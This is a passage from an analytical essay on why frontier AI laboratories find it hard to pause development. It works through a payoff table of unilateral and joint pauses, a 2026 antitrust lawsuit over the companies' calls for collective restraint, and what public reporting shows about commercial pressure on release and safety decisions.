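| Outcome for one laboratory | Idle machines cost $1 billion | Idle machines cost $3.5 billion |
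|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 0 | 0 |
| It pauses alone | −$4.5 billion | −$7 billion |
| Only the other pauses | +$6.5 billion | +$6.5 billion |
| Both pause | +$2 billion | −$0.5 billion |

When idle machines cost $1 billion, each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would gain from a joint pause that they could enforce. At $3.5 billion, even a joint pause would leave both worse off. Large fixed costs can therefore make a laboratory reluctant to pause even if its competitors would pause too. In practice, a joint pause would be harder to arrange than in this example because there are more than two laboratories, some of them are in China, and each would need proof that the others had stopped.

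More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Critics said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The first column offers only a partial answer to this criticism, because pausing alone is expensive in the example but the laboratory could still choose to do it.

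### The antitrust lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

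To win, the plaintiffs must show there was an agreement. Four executives can each say that a slowdown would be good without promising one another anything. The day after the suit was filed, the Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra, which would be unlikely if it had agreed to hold back.

A formal agreement to pause would carry more legal risk. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause.

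Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both have a point, because under current law a company can test its models, publish the results and pause its own training, but it takes a serious legal risk if it agrees with competitors on when they will all stop.

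The case against an antitrust exemption is that the companies could use it to protect their profits. Integration increases this risk because some of them are also one another's suppliers and shareholders. Discussing how to pause development could easily reveal how much compute each company has ordered. A sensible exemption would cover discussions of danger thresholds, test results and ways to verify a pause, but not prices, customers or future orders. Government officials should also attend these discussions, although Amodei didn't think they needed to.

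A law could avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same order haven't made an agreement with one another. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei proposes letting the government stop dangerous releases. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, so neither a law nor a waiver seems likely soon.

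### Where money has influenced a decision

Competition is the best-documented influence on these promises, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's revised promises to pause both explicitly depend on what rivals do. Neither company has attributed these policy changes to a particular compute bill or investor.

There is less evidence about how the firms spend money internally. Accounts of the GPU shortage on OpenAI's Superalignment team are good evidence that safety research lost out to other work, but they don't show that the company released an unsafe model as a result.

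Reuters' sources described more direct pressure. They said Anthropic was weighing a release before its public share sale, while some investors worried about Astra and wanted profits sooner. One source also said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. The report is evidence that commercial and safety questions arose in the same discussions, but not that Anthropic shortened a test. By contrast, OpenAI's Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying concerns about AI safety made it a bad time, though he may also have had commercial reasons.

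No public document shows a laboratory releasing a model early because it had to pay a lease or meet one of Google's revenue targets. It is reasonable to infer that such obligations make delay less attractive, but OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's month-long delay show that firms with enormous bills sometimes pause or delay anyway. Better evidence would have to come from board minutes or internal messages written at the time of a release. If the antitrust case reaches discovery, the companies may have to hand over some of these records.
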